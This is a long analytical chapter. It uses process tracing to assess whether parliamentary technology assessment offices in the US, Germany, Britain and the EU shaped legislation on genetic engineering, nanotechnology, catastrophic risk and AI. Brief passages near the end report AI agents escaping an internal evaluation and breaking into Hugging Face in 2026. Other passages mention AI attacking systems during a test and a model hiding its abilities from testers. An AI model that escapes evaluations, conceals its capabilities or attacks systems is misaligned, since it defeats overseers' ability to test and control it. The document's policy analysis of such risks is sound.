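An office can judge a risk well and still have no influence on the law. A law that follows a report may also have had other causes, because members of Congress hear from agencies, companies, constituents and one another. Political scientists address this problem with process tracing, in which they reconstruct a decision step by step and look for evidence that fits one explanation better than its rivals.

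Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorted such evidence by how much it can prove. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is finished, but passing only keeps it alive. Passing a "smoking-gun test" confirms an explanation, while failing one merely weakens it. For a report and a law, three tests do most of the work:

- Timing: the report, or testimony drawn from it, came before the decision.
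- Content: the decision contains something distinctive that was in the report.
- Link: participants or documents connect the two.

Timing is a hoop test. A clear link, such as a sponsor who says that a report prompted a clause, is close to a smoking gun. The content test can be strong or almost worthless, depending on how likely the same content would have been without the report:

P(influence | match) = P(match | influence) × P(influence) / P(match)

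Suppose there is a 20% chance that a report influenced a law, and a 90% chance that such influence would produce a match between the two texts. If the texts would match 80% of the time without any influence, finding a match raises the probability of influence only to 22%. If they would match just 5% of the time without influence, finding a match raises it to 82%.

OTA's habit of listing options makes it hard to find a convincing match between a report and a law. Its eight options on genetic engineering were so varied that almost anything Congress did would have resembled one of them. A law can also have more than one explanation, as Collier noted in a 2019 addendum. A lawsuit might force Congress to act while a report helps it decide what to do.

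### The recombinant DNA bills

Thirty representatives asked OTA for a study in 1976, and by the following spring, before OTA had reported, Congress was considering several bills. *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977), in the Environmental Law Reporter, compared them. All would have had the health department license laboratories, inspect them and penalise violations. Two would have turned the NIH guidelines into law and set up a commission to study the effects of the research. Two others, from Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger, would have made researchers pay for any injury they caused, even if they had not been careless. The Carter administration's bill would have overridden local rules unless they were at least as strict as the federal ones.

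The Environmental Law Reporter expected legislation to take final shape "very soon", but none passed. *The Rutabaga That Ate Pittsburgh* (Vandenbergh, 1986) counted at least twelve failed bills on the research. NIH's guidelines already covered most university work, many scientists lobbied against a statute, and the evidence of danger was weakening.

OTA published its report in 1981, three years after the last of these debates, so the report could not have influenced them. Even a later law that matched the report would be weak evidence of its influence, because the ideas could have come from the earlier bills. Members of Congress had already proposed OTA's Option D, making the guidelines binding on everyone, in bills in 1977, so OTA could not have claimed much credit if Congress had adopted it in 1982. The bills also included strict liability, which Bumpers and Ottinger had proposed and OTA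 left out of its options.

In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1981* (1982), its director, John Gibbons, described the genetics study as "mostly oriented toward foresight" rather than as a guide to pending legislation. He contrasted it with a study of where to base the MX nuclear missile, which Congress and the executive branch had used widely that year. A study of cancer risks had brought requests for testimony on toxic dumps and food safety laws. For the genetics study, Gibbons cited strong sales, a book club selection and a Japanese translation. He would probably have mentioned any influence on legislation as well, since OTA had every reason to advertise its influence in an annual report.

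The summary in that annual report also went further than the study. Gibbons wrote that OTA had found the "current self-imposed safety regulations" apparently appropriate, which sounds like support for leaving the rules alone. This may have reassured members who might otherwise have revived the bills. But Congress had already let the bills die without OTA's help, and only a statement from a member or committee would show that the report prevented their revival.

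### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

Congress did hear from OTA once companies and universities wanted to release engineered microbes outdoors. Geoffrey Karny, a senior analyst at OTA, testified to two House subcommittees in 1983. According to Vandenbergh, Karny said that laboratory research had never led to a reported incident endangering people or the environment. He also explained that deliberate releases were different because laboratory strains usually die outside, while a microbe meant for a field has to survive there long enough to work.

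The matter became urgent when the activist Jeremy Rifkin and others sued over NIH's approval of a test of the frost-protection bacteria on potato plants. In 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the test under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, because NIH had not properly examined the environmental effects. An appeals court agreed the next year, writing that "ignoring possible environmental consequences will not suffice", though it lifted Sirica's ban on approving other releases.

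The ruling did not cover companies. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved essentially the same experiment by a private company, on 2,400 strawberry plants, and another judge refused to stop it. OTA had worried in 1981 about the gap between federally funded and commercial work, and that gap was still causing problems four years later.

Biotechnology companies were also unsure which agency they had to satisfy, and some were putting off investment. A White House working group with members from 15 agencies published a proposal in December 1984, a revision in November 1985 and the final Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology in June 1986. The framework divided regulation among agencies under existing laws, and Congress did not pass a new statute. The group also proposed scientific committees to keep the agencies' decisions consistent.

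The timing and some of the content are consistent with OTA having influenced the framework. The framework combined OTA's Option A, leaving policy to the agencies, with much of Option B, a report on the agencies' powers and intentions. OTA's Option E would have required an impact statement before any release, and the courts had imposed part of that requirement on federally funded research. But the courts relied on a law older than OTA, and almost any government would ask agencies to explain their powers when companies complain of confusion.

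Karny's testimony links OTA to Congress, but the working group belonged to the executive branch. Vandenbergh attributed the pressure for coordination to scientists and industry. The note cites OTA's 1981 report for the drugs and chemicals that the new techniques might soon produce, and Karny for the risks. OTA had become a useful source for people who wrote about biotechnology, and it probably helped some of them understand why a release needed different rules from a laboratory experiment. But this does not show that the framework would have been different without OTA.

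The case that the 1988 report on field tests shaped law is weaker. The framework was already in place, and OTA mostly considered how agencies should apply it. In a 1992 policy, the White House told agencies to judge an introduced organism by the risk it posed, not by the technique used to make it. OTA had given similar advice, but a National Academy of Sciences committee had made the same argument in 1987, so the similarity is very weak evidence that OTA influenced the policy.

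### Missile defence software

OTA's 1988 study of Reagan's missile shield had a better chance of shaping law, because it came out when Congress was voting on the programme's budget every year. The study drew attention, including a rebuttal from the Heritage Foundation.

Congress gave the programme less than Reagan wanted that year, and in August he vetoed a defence bill partly over its treatment of missile defence. But Congress had cut his requests from the start, and would probably have done so again even if OTA had not written about software.

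The evidence would be stronger if Congress had changed something OTA had singled out, for example by putting more money into systems that keep working after a failure or by making deployment depend on realistic software tests. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 instead set a goal of deploying a limited ground-based system by 1996. Such a system would need simpler software, which fits OTA's warning. But the Soviet Union was breaking up by then, and Iraq had recently fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, so Congress had other good reasons to prefer a smaller system.

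### The nanotechnology act of 2003

The American technology law that dealt most directly with a speculative catastrophe was the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, signed in December 2003, eight years after OTA closed. The act mainly funded and coordinated research, and the House version authorised $2.4 billion over three years for research at five agencies. The act also ordered the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study self-replicating machines.

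OTA's 1991 box on molecular machines appeared well before the act, early enough to have influenced it. When Smith reviewed the field in 1998, OTA's was the earliest of five major reports on it, yet the United States still had no national policy. The later reports, from RAND, the National Academy of Sciences, the National Science Foundation and a Defense Department panel, were more enthusiastic, and several called for better coordination of research. They are more plausible influences on the act's main purpose than OTA's box.

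On 9 April 2003 the House science committee held a hearing, published as *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). The staff's briefing paper traced the public concern to Bill Joy's essay in Wired and to *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 novel about swarms of predatory nanorobots. It also quoted a National Academy review at length. It did not mention OTA, although the committee was about to discuss the runaway machines that OTA's sections on danger had described to Congress 12 years earlier.

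Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, the organisation founded to promote Drexler's ideas, made one request for the bill, a feasibility review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would argue their cases before "a group of unbiased physicists". She thought the answer would be useful either way, because fear of this remote technology was spreading to ordinary nanotechnology. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, said that most academic researchers saw serious problems with the idea of self-replicating machines, and that the money should instead go to studying the health and environmental effects of products people were already using.

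Representative Brad Sherman asked each witness how long nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. Ray Kurzweil said 26 years, Colvin 45, and Peterson 25 to 30. Langdon Winner, a political scientist, said he hoped it would never happen.

Sherman and Representative Chris Bell then tried to reserve 5% of the research money for studying effects on society. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that the committee rejected this after a "spirited debate" about grey goo. It accepted cheaper proposals. One made agencies report to Congress each year on their work on societal and ethical concerns, according to the Congressional Record (2003). Another required this work to cover the possible development of non-human intelligence, and Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* named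 Sherman as its sponsor. The House passed the bill in May by 405 to 19, according to ProPublica.

The final act kept Sherman's subject. It told the national programme to consider the use of nanotechnology in developing AI that exceeds human capacity, which made it an early federal law to mention such AI at all. Its list of topics for the National Research Council included:

- self-replicating machines and their release into natural environments;
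- encryption;
- defensive technologies;
- the enhancement of human intelligence, and artificial intelligence.

Encryption is an unusual item in a list of nanotechnology risks, but it matches Kurzweil's written testimony, which described machines that could copy themselves only after receiving an encrypted code. Kurzweil also repeated the Foresight Institute's rule that replicators must not be able to multiply in a natural environment, and argued at length for investing in defensive technologies. Three of the listed items therefore appear in his statement to the committee that was writing the House bill. A drafter could have found some of this in the institute's public guidelines, but the combination is distinctive enough that Kurzweil and the institute quite likely influenced the list.

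By the same test, the evidence that OTA shaped the act is much weaker. OTA's own contribution was the protoassembler milestone, and the act contains nothing like it. Both texts express a general worry about self-replication, but this is poor evidence that OTA's report influenced the act, because both drew on Drexler, who had advised OTA and founded the institute whose president testified in 2003.

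The act ordered a one-time study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for making materials and devices, which was not quite what Peterson had asked for. In self-assembly, molecules join by themselves because of their shape and chemistry, without a programmable machine to position them. Nanotechnology Now's *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003) criticized the act for leaving out the possibility that most needed checking. The wording probably took its final form in the Senate, where Ron Wyden, John McCain and others submitted an amendment to their own version of the bill that November.

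The National Research Council published its answer, *A Matter of Size*, in 2006. The committee found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient manufacturing by precisely placed chemical reactions might eventually become, or which research would lead there. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. On responsible development, the committee focused mostly on nanomaterials already in use or close to it, and found too little data to assess their risks rigorously.

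This came closest to the feasibility study that RAND had wanted in 1995 and TAB in 2003. It was a reasonable answer, but it gave Congress nothing to act on. The committee neither dismissed molecular manufacturing nor named a result that should prompt lawmakers to revisit the subject. OTA's forgotten milestone would have been useful here, because the act required only one study and the experiments the committee asked for would come later, if at all.

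### A law about catastrophes in general

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 covers extreme risks together, whereas Congress had previously dealt with them one technology at a time. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters sponsored the act, which Congress passed that December as part of the annual defence bill. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must assess such risks, with a first report due within a year and another every ten years.

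The act calls for expert estimates of likelihood over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for particular threats where these are feasible and credible. The legislative offices have mostly avoided such estimates. The act settles, at least for one report, the old argument over whether to assign probabilities to disasters that have never happened.

The act does not seem to have followed from a technology assessment report, but it led to an assessment that RAND researchers published in October 2024, nearly a year late. The assessment covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI, but not molecular manufacturing. It concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to increase over the next decade.

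Ten years between assessments is sensible for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI, given that the 2024 assessment came out before AI agents had attacked anyone's systems during a test. Requiring updates to the section on any fast-moving hazard would have added little work.

### Bills on advanced AI

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill is a useful test of whether GAO or the Congressional Research Service (CRS) has had more success. It would make companies put their most advanced AI systems through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and loss of control is among the dangers it addresses. The findings at the start of the bill cite neither GAO nor CRS.

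This is only weak evidence against influence, because American bills seldom cite their sources. CRS also advises members in confidential memos, so its best work on a bill may never become public. Its 2025 survey of AI regulation came before the bill, but people working on the subject already knew the survey's main point, that broad federal powers were lacking.

GAO's strongest work on AI, its covert tests of four chatbots, came too late to influence Hawley and Blumenthal's bill as introduced. GAO published the tests in November 2026, more than a year after the bill's introduction. If a member of Congress now proposes regular covert testing of chatbots after release, that would be a fairly distinctive match with GAO's work, and it would be worth asking the member's staff where the idea came from.

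The cases compare as follows:

| Decision | Timing | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA bills, 1977–78 | Fails; OTA published in 1981 | The bills contained some of OTA's options first | None possible |
| Coordinated Framework, 1986 | Passes | Weak; resembles Options A and B | Karny's testimony to Congress, but no known tie to the White House group |
| White House policy on releases, 1992 | Passes | Weak; the National Academy had said the same in 1987 | None known |
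| Missile defence budgets and the 1991 act | Passes | Weak; cuts began before the study | Critics responded to the study, but no known tie to votes |
| Nanotechnology act, 2003 | Passes | Fails for OTA's milestone; strong for Kurzweil's testimony | Hearing and amendments point to the witnesses and Sherman |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, 2022 | No obvious earlier report | RAND's assessment followed the act | None known |
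| AI Risk Evaluation Act, introduced 2025 | Passes for CRS; fails for GAO's covert tests | Nothing distinctive | No citation in the bill's findings |

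## Whether the reports shaped law in Britain and Europe

Germany passed its Genetic Engineering Act in 1990, three years after the Bundestag's inquiry commission asked for binding safety rules. This sequence suggests influence more strongly than any of the American cases does. If any parliamentary study of a technology's unknown dangers changed a law, it was most likely this one, although the commission was not a technology assessment office.

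### Germany's commission and the Genetic Engineering Act

The research ministry had tried to legislate before. Its 1978 safety guidelines bound only federally funded laboratories, and the ministry planned a bill to make them law. Leading scientific organisations lobbied against the bill, and the ministry dropped it in 1981 (Gill 1995, *Splicing genes, splitting society*).

The Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD) each proposed a commission in 1984. The Greens wanted it to work out how to stop genetic engineering experiments, with some listed exceptions. The SPD wanted a study of opportunities and risks, and agreed on one with the governing Christian Democrats. Nine members of parliament and eight outside experts then met 55 times over more than two years, mostly in private.

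Gill (1991), in *Die Bundestags-Enquete zur Gentechnik*, describes how the Bundestag's commission on genetic engineering dealt with a danger that nobody could measure. The biologist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker told the commission that the main danger of the technology was its success. People would spread the organisms they found most useful, other varieties would disappear, and too few unusual individuals might remain to survive a new disease. When members asked whether his theory could predict the result of an experiment, Weizsäcker admitted that he had no hard data yet. The commission dropped the idea of a longer study from him and wrote to ten scientists instead. Nearly all the ecologists among them advised caution, because people could hardly predict what even an ordinary species would do in a new place. Supporters of the technology then accepted a five-year moratorium on releasing engineered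 microbes.

The commission also wanted binding safety rules for laboratories and factories. The order of events matters for judging its influence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1986 | The cabinet tells the health minister to consider legislation and to use the commission's results |
| January 1987 | The commission reports |
| September 1988 | The Bundesrat, where the state governments vote, puts some genetic engineering under pollution law |
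| January 1989 | The health minister recommends a law |
| Spring 1989 | Officials produce a first draft |
| October 1989 | The Bundestag backs most of the commission's recommendations, but not the moratorium |
| November 1989 | A court halts an insulin plant |
| Spring 1990 | The Bundestag passes the Act, and the European Community adopts two directives on the same subject |

The best evidence of influence is the health minister's report, *Bericht des Bundesministers für Jugend, Familie, Frauen und Gesundheit über gesetzliche Regelungen* (Bundesregierung, 1989). The cabinet had asked about a quick, narrow law that would only license laboratories. The minister advised against it for five reasons, one of which was that the commission wanted much broader rules, so the Bundestag might not pass a narrow bill. The people preparing the law thus recorded at the time that the commission's views had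 affected its scope, and the American cases lack this kind of documented link.

The minister also gave other reasons for the law's scope. The European directives would cover both closed facilities and deliberate releases, and someone had already applied to release an engineered plant. These reasons weaken the case for the commission's influence, because the government could have chosen the same scope without the commission.

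Gill thought that citizens' groups, the Bundesrat and the courts had mattered far more. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin with engineered bacteria near Frankfurt. Environmental groups delayed the plant, and the dispute drew attention to the lack of binding rules for production, according to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*. The state of Hesse, which needed a legal basis for approving the plant, took the matter to the Bundesrat. The resulting rules required public proceedings before anyone could build such a factory. Many objections came in, officials had little expertise, and for a while no plant could get approval. Industry, which had opposed a special law, then asked for one.

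The court in Kassel went further and ordered Hoechst to stop building, ruling that nobody could construct or operate such plants until parliament specifically allowed the technology. Companies had previously been able to carry on under voluntary guidelines while politicians argued, but now the factory had to stay closed until parliament passed a law. This probably explains why the Bundestag finished the Act within about six months.

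The ruling doesn't explain why the government began work on the bill. Gill's later account places the bill after the ruling, but his earlier one dates the first draft to the spring before it, and the minister's report supports the earlier date. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* also reported on the day of the ruling that the government was already working on legislation. Some preparation came even before the Bundesrat intervened. In June 1988 the research committee of the Deutscher Bundestag said that ministries and committees were working closely together on the commission's recommendations. The committee gave this as a reason to reject a Green motion, though, so it may have exaggerated.

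The European directives are a strong rival explanation for why Germany passed a law, though not for when it did. The minister had pointed out that voluntary guidelines could not implement the directives, so Germany would soon have needed a law even if the commission had never met. Gill, however, thought that domestic conflict would have produced the Act without any directives.

The commission therefore probably helped to broaden the Act and gave officials proposals to start from, but it was not the main reason Germany had an Act by 1990. The Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, states in a timeline that the commission's report contributed to the Act, which is accurate but incomplete. Gill's harsher verdict partly reflects his view that the commission should have debated whether society wanted the technology at all.

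The moratorium, which dealt most directly with unknown harm, was the one recommendation that failed. The Act instead required permission for a release, and the authority had to approve an application that met the legal criteria. In a March motion, *Entschließungsantrag der Fraktion der SPD* (1990), the Social Democrats quoted the commission's demand for binding rules and complained that the bill did not go far enough. Among other things, they wanted unlimited liability and a ban on military research.

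Lawmakers can use liability rules to deal with harms they can't foresee, but the Act did so only within limits. A company had to pay for damage from its organisms even if nobody could have known of the danger, but the Act capped the payment at 160 million Deutsche Mark and excluded damage to the wider environment. Gill remarked that parliament seemed to think it could decide by majority vote what a Chernobyl of genetic engineering would cost. He also traced the strict liability to German environmental law in general, so the rule is not evidence of the commission's influence.

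The commission's influence soon faded. In late 1990 the government reported on how it was carrying out the recommendations and disagreed with many of the proposed restrictions. When the research committee reviewed the government's report in 1992, it mostly discussed German competitiveness. In its own report, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1992), the committee asked the government to loosen the Act, over the SPD's opposition. A 1993 amendment relaxed the rules for low-risk laboratories and abolished oral hearings on field trials.

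TAB's study of biological safety came too late to inform either the Act or its amendment. The research committee requested the study in June 1990, after the Bundestag had passed the Act. The Bundestag published it as *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik* in March 1994, a few months after amending the Act.

### Denmark legislated first

Denmark passed a gene technology law in June 1986, before the German commission reported. The law banned the release of engineered organisms unless the environment minister made an exception, a rule similar to one the German Greens had proposed two years earlier. It put the burden of proof on the applicant without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of a disaster.

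Denmark's 1986 gene technology law predates the consensus conferences that people often associate with Danish policy on the subject, so they can't have influenced it. In a consensus conference, a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts in public and then writes recommendations. The Danish Board of Technology, the parliament's assessment body, held its first one in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming.

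The conference does seem to have affected a smaller decision. The citizens opposed public funding for genetically engineering animals, and parliament left such work out of its first biotechnology research programme. The panel made a specific recommendation before members had settled the budget, which gave it an advantage over a list of options on a subject that nobody was about to vote on.

### A minister's reply to POST

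POST's 1996 report on nanotechnology received a documented government response, which most of the American cases lack. In November of that year a Labour member, Adam Ingram, asked what the government thought of the report. According to Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament, the science minister, Ian Taylor, replied that he had considered it carefully and that it recognised the long-term public support for nanotechnology. He also mentioned two new projects, one of them a national centre for microelectronics.

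Another Labour member, Paul Flynn, followed up in February 1997 by asking about a formal research programme, one of POST's options. Taylor's answers amounted to a refusal (Hansard, 1997). He thought each scientific field should decide for itself how much nanotechnology it needed. He also denied that the government's Foresight programme had neglected the subject, pointing out that more than half of its panels had chosen related topics as priorities.

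Taylor's figures were less reassuring. Government support totalled more than £135 million over five years, but new grants from the main funding council halved from £40.8 million in 1994–95 to £19.9 million in 1995–96, and rose only to £22.5 million the following year. The value of new grants can vary from year to year because some projects are large, but the fall was consistent with POST's warning about funding. The questions made these figures easier for members to find.

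Taylor also referred Flynn to a report, *Making it in Miniature*, which he credited to the government's Office of Science and Technology. The title and year match POST's report, so the minister was probably using POST's work to answer a question about the state of the field. A researcher who searched only for POST's name would miss this use.

The exchange added to the record but did not change policy. Taylor said the funding council was about to review its nanotechnology research, though he did not connect this with POST. Britain started a £90 million national programme only in 2003, under a different government and after the United States had started a much larger one.

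Neither member asked about self-replicating machines, which POST's summary had not mentioned. Ministers took up the subject after newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, and the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology's risks. The two academies reported the next year that they had found no sign of mainstream scientists trying to build self-replicating machines.

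### The Lords committee on extreme risks

In 2020 the House of Lords set up a committee to examine how Britain prepares for disasters in general. The committee devoted one of its January hearings to technology, with witnesses from two Cambridge research centres, Rolls-Royce and the Financial Times (House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2021).

Simon Beard, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised the government's national security risk assessment for covering only the immediate future and treating risks as sudden events from outside. He said it gave much attention to attacks, some to accidents and very little to failures that spread through connected systems. He also objected that it was secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly.

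Stephen Cave, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, objected to listing technologies as separate risks alongside flooding. He compared AI to steam power, saying that a committee studying steam engines 200 years ago might have written rules about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of war. Cave suggested starting with a few outcomes to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking which technologies made each one more likely. This approach would suit loss of control, which could happen through many systems, but it could hide a danger that belongs mostly to one technology. An assessor would probably need to list both outcomes and technologies.

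The committee reported in December 2021 and asked the government to look further ahead and be more open. The government replied in March 2022 but left many of the details to a resilience strategy it was already preparing. Officials then began assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. The 2023 National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, disclosed much more than earlier editions. The government also began to treat AI partly as a chronic risk, meaning one that develops over time.

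These changes resemble what the witnesses and the committee wanted, and they came afterwards. But the Cabinet Office had also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods in 2021, so the committee was one of at least two plausible influences. Five years is still a short period for a technology whose worst effects might take longer to appear.

The committee didn't need POST to bring extreme risks to its attention, because one of its members, the astronomer Martin Rees, had helped found the centre where Beard worked.

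### British committees and AI

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard about misaligned AI in January 2023, almost a year before POST published its long briefing on the technology. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript of that hearing. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, illustrated a badly specified goal with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908. He told members that the dog received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in every other day.

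Later in the session Michael Cohen, an Oxford doctoral researcher, said that AI with superhuman abilities could kill everyone. The committee's interim report in August listed 12 challenges for governing AI, including existential risk. Gajjar's briefing for POST came out in December, too late to have influenced that list.

It also came too late to explain the government's main practical step, a taskforce on advanced models that ministers announced in April 2023 and turned into the AI Safety Institute that November. The Commons hearing came earlier, but so did the release of ChatGPT and a great deal of direct contact between ministers, companies and researchers.

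A second inquiry, by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, led to a report on large language models in February 2024. POST's briefing came out before the report, but after the committee had taken most of its evidence. The peers described both passive and active loss of control, which they must have got from another source, because the briefing did not explain how AI might cause an existential disaster. POST also advises committees informally, which leaves little public record, so its staff may have contributed in ways that comparing the texts would not reveal.

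The peers put the chance of an existential disaster above zero but did not expect one within three years. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, attacked this position when the House debated the report that November. In *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Strasburger (2024) said that three years was not very reassuring for anyone who hoped to live longer. He compared precautions to fire insurance and complained that the committee had given the subject seven paragraphs out of 259.

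Counting paragraphs is a rough way to measure concern, and the committee had dealt separately with other catastrophes, such as the release of a biological weapon. Strasburger's point about the time horizon was stronger. "Non-zero" is as vague as the Lords Library's "uncertain", and a catastrophe ruled out for the next three years could still happen in the fourth.

He also quoted the committee's finding that there were "no warning indicators" for a rapid, uncontrollable growth in AI's abilities. The committee still hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people understood the technology better. Concern might decline, but without indicators nobody would know when to become more worried. The finding was a good reason to ask POST or the new institute to propose indicators.

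In its final report, published in May 2024 just before a general election, the Commons committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate. The new Labour government promised that July to seek requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the time peers debated loss of control in January 2026.

### The European Parliament's resolution on robots

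In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robots. The resolution cites a STOA study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as robots and drones that connect computing to the physical world. This clearly links the office's work to a decision by its parliament, though the resolution was not a law.

The link does not extend to the resolution's remark about extreme risk. The first draft, presented in May 2016 by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people were unprepared, might threaten their control over it and even the survival of the species. Members shortened this to say only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

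STOA published its study in June 2016, after the draft, but it could still have influenced the draft because its officials had been working with Delvaux's committee for some time. The study mostly covered practical matters such as care for disabled people, farming, transport and jobs, and STOA probably contributed to the resolution's treatment of those subjects. The warning about human survival seems to have come from elsewhere, and the Parliament removed most of it.

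Extreme risk then became less prominent. The Parliament set up a special committee on AI in September 2020, and after 18 months its members adopted their recommendations by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. In announcing the vote, the Parliament said that public debate should focus on AI's enormous potential to complement people. It also warned about mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and Europe's weak position in the technology race. The announcement did not mention AI escaping human control or cite any STOA paper.

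### How systemic risk got into the AI Act

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI according to its use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring. This left a gap for models that people could use for almost anything. National governments began discussing such general-purpose AI later that year, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made regulating it urgent.

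The European Parliament's research service published a short note on general-purpose AI in March 2023, in time for the Parliament's June vote on its position on the AI Act. But the member states' governments had already included general-purpose AI in their own version of the bill, so the note cannot have introduced the idea.

A better-documented influence came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The members leading the Parliament's work on the bill, including Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, replied in April with their own letter. They found some of the institute's statements alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they promised rules for very powerful AI.

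Negotiators added a separate category for models with "systemic risk" to the EU's AI Act in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. The passage in the Act's preamble that explains these risks repeats ten consecutive words from the Bletchley declaration's warning about "unintended issues of control". Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have written those words independently, and the preamble also refers to "international approaches". This is the strongest match by the content test in any of the American or European cases, and it points to a diplomatic summit as the source.

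The same passage mentions models that copy themselves. Software is much easier to copy than a robot, so the lawmakers were not directly contradicting Boucher's "centuries from now", but they clearly weren't relying on it, and the Act does not cite STOA.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model and protect it against theft, reduce any serious risks, and report serious incidents. Unlike OTA's protoassembler milestone, this review trigger is measurable, and an authority is responsible for watching for it. But the amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger. A better training method could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, though the Commission can designate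 such a model itself or change the threshold.

These duties took effect in August 2025. A month earlier, independent experts appointed by the Commission had completed a voluntary code that shows companies how to comply. It names four risks they must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 it proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses, but not the duties on systemic risk.

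The Act still generally excludes research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, which is when loss of control might first appear. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from an internal evaluation, so the reporting duty could fail to cover a similar incident with an unreleased model.

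## What surveys, usage records and the closure of the American office show

A report can change what legislators know or worry about without affecting any law, so searching statutes will miss part of an office's influence. Researchers have tried to find the rest by asking legislators and their staff what they use. They can also count citations and downloads, or study the US Congress, which closed its office in 1995.

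### Knowing, thinking and doing

European assessors had no common idea of what their work was supposed to achieve. In 2002 and 2003 the European Commission paid for a project called TAMI, which Decker and Ladikas (2004), in *EU-Projekt*, described as an attempt to start a structured dialogue among assessors and between assessors and policymakers. Its members counted as an effect any change in what the people in a debate about technology know, think or do. Applied to loss of control over AI, the three levels might look like this:

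| Level of effect | What the project meant | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Raising knowledge | People understand the technology, the conflict around it or the choices available | A peer can explain how a model might hide its abilities from testers |
| Forming attitudes | The subject joins the political agenda, or people see their opponents' views differently | A committee that had ignored the risk holds an inquiry |
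| Starting action | Lawmakers order more research, change how they decide, or pass a law | Parliament makes companies report escapes from test environments |

TAMI's members thought an office was much more likely to increase knowledge than to bring about a law, because lobbying, party bargains and existing policies all come between a study and a vote. They relied on their own experience and some earlier case studies, and did not measure how often either effect occurred. Many were assessors themselves, so they had an interest in not being judged by whether laws changed. The distinction is still useful, since STOA's four essays on AI may have taught some members of the European Parliament what the experts disagreed about, even though the essays changed no law that anyone can point to.

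An office could fairly easily test whether a briefing informs members by sending it to a random half of them and then asking everyone the same few questions. With 65 replies from each half, the test would detect a rise in correct answers from 20% to 40% about seven times in ten, but would usually miss a rise from 20% to 25%. Existing surveys mostly ask people what they use, which is easier to answer but less informative.

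### What people in the British Parliament use

Kenny, Rose and colleagues surveyed 125 people for *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017): 24 MPs, 35 members of MPs' staff and 66 officials who work for Parliament. They also interviewed 62 people, 30 of whom had taken the survey, and observed two select committees and the progress of two bills. Members of the House of Lords gave interviews but did not take the survey.

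Several of the researchers worked or had worked for POST, and one aim was to help it improve, which makes their modest findings about it easier to believe. They asked people which of 15 sources they used most regularly, and people could choose as many as they liked. Five of 23 MPs, four of 32 MPs' staff and seven of 52 officials chose POST, or 15% of everyone who answered. Among both MPs and their staff, 78% chose the Commons Library. The sample wasn't random, and people who agree to answer questions about research probably like research more than their colleagues do. Even in a random sample, five out of 23 would be compatible with anything from about 10% to 40% of all MPs.

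The survey also misses indirect use. Committees and their staff draw on POST's briefings, so an MP may rely on POST's work without knowing it. One official who worked for a Lords committee admitted to knowing "virtually nothing about POST", though one peer claimed to read everything it produced. An MP said that members of all parties accepted the Commons Library's notes as "beyond dispute". If that view is typical, a few sentences about loss of control in a Library briefing may influence MPs more than a longer discussion elsewhere.

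Of 85 people, 83 agreed that research was useful in their work, but people in Parliament counted almost any kind of information as research, so the types they used are more informative than that agreement. Eleven of 12 MPs said they often used statistics and only three said the same of expert opinion, whereas 46 of 49 officials chose expert opinion.

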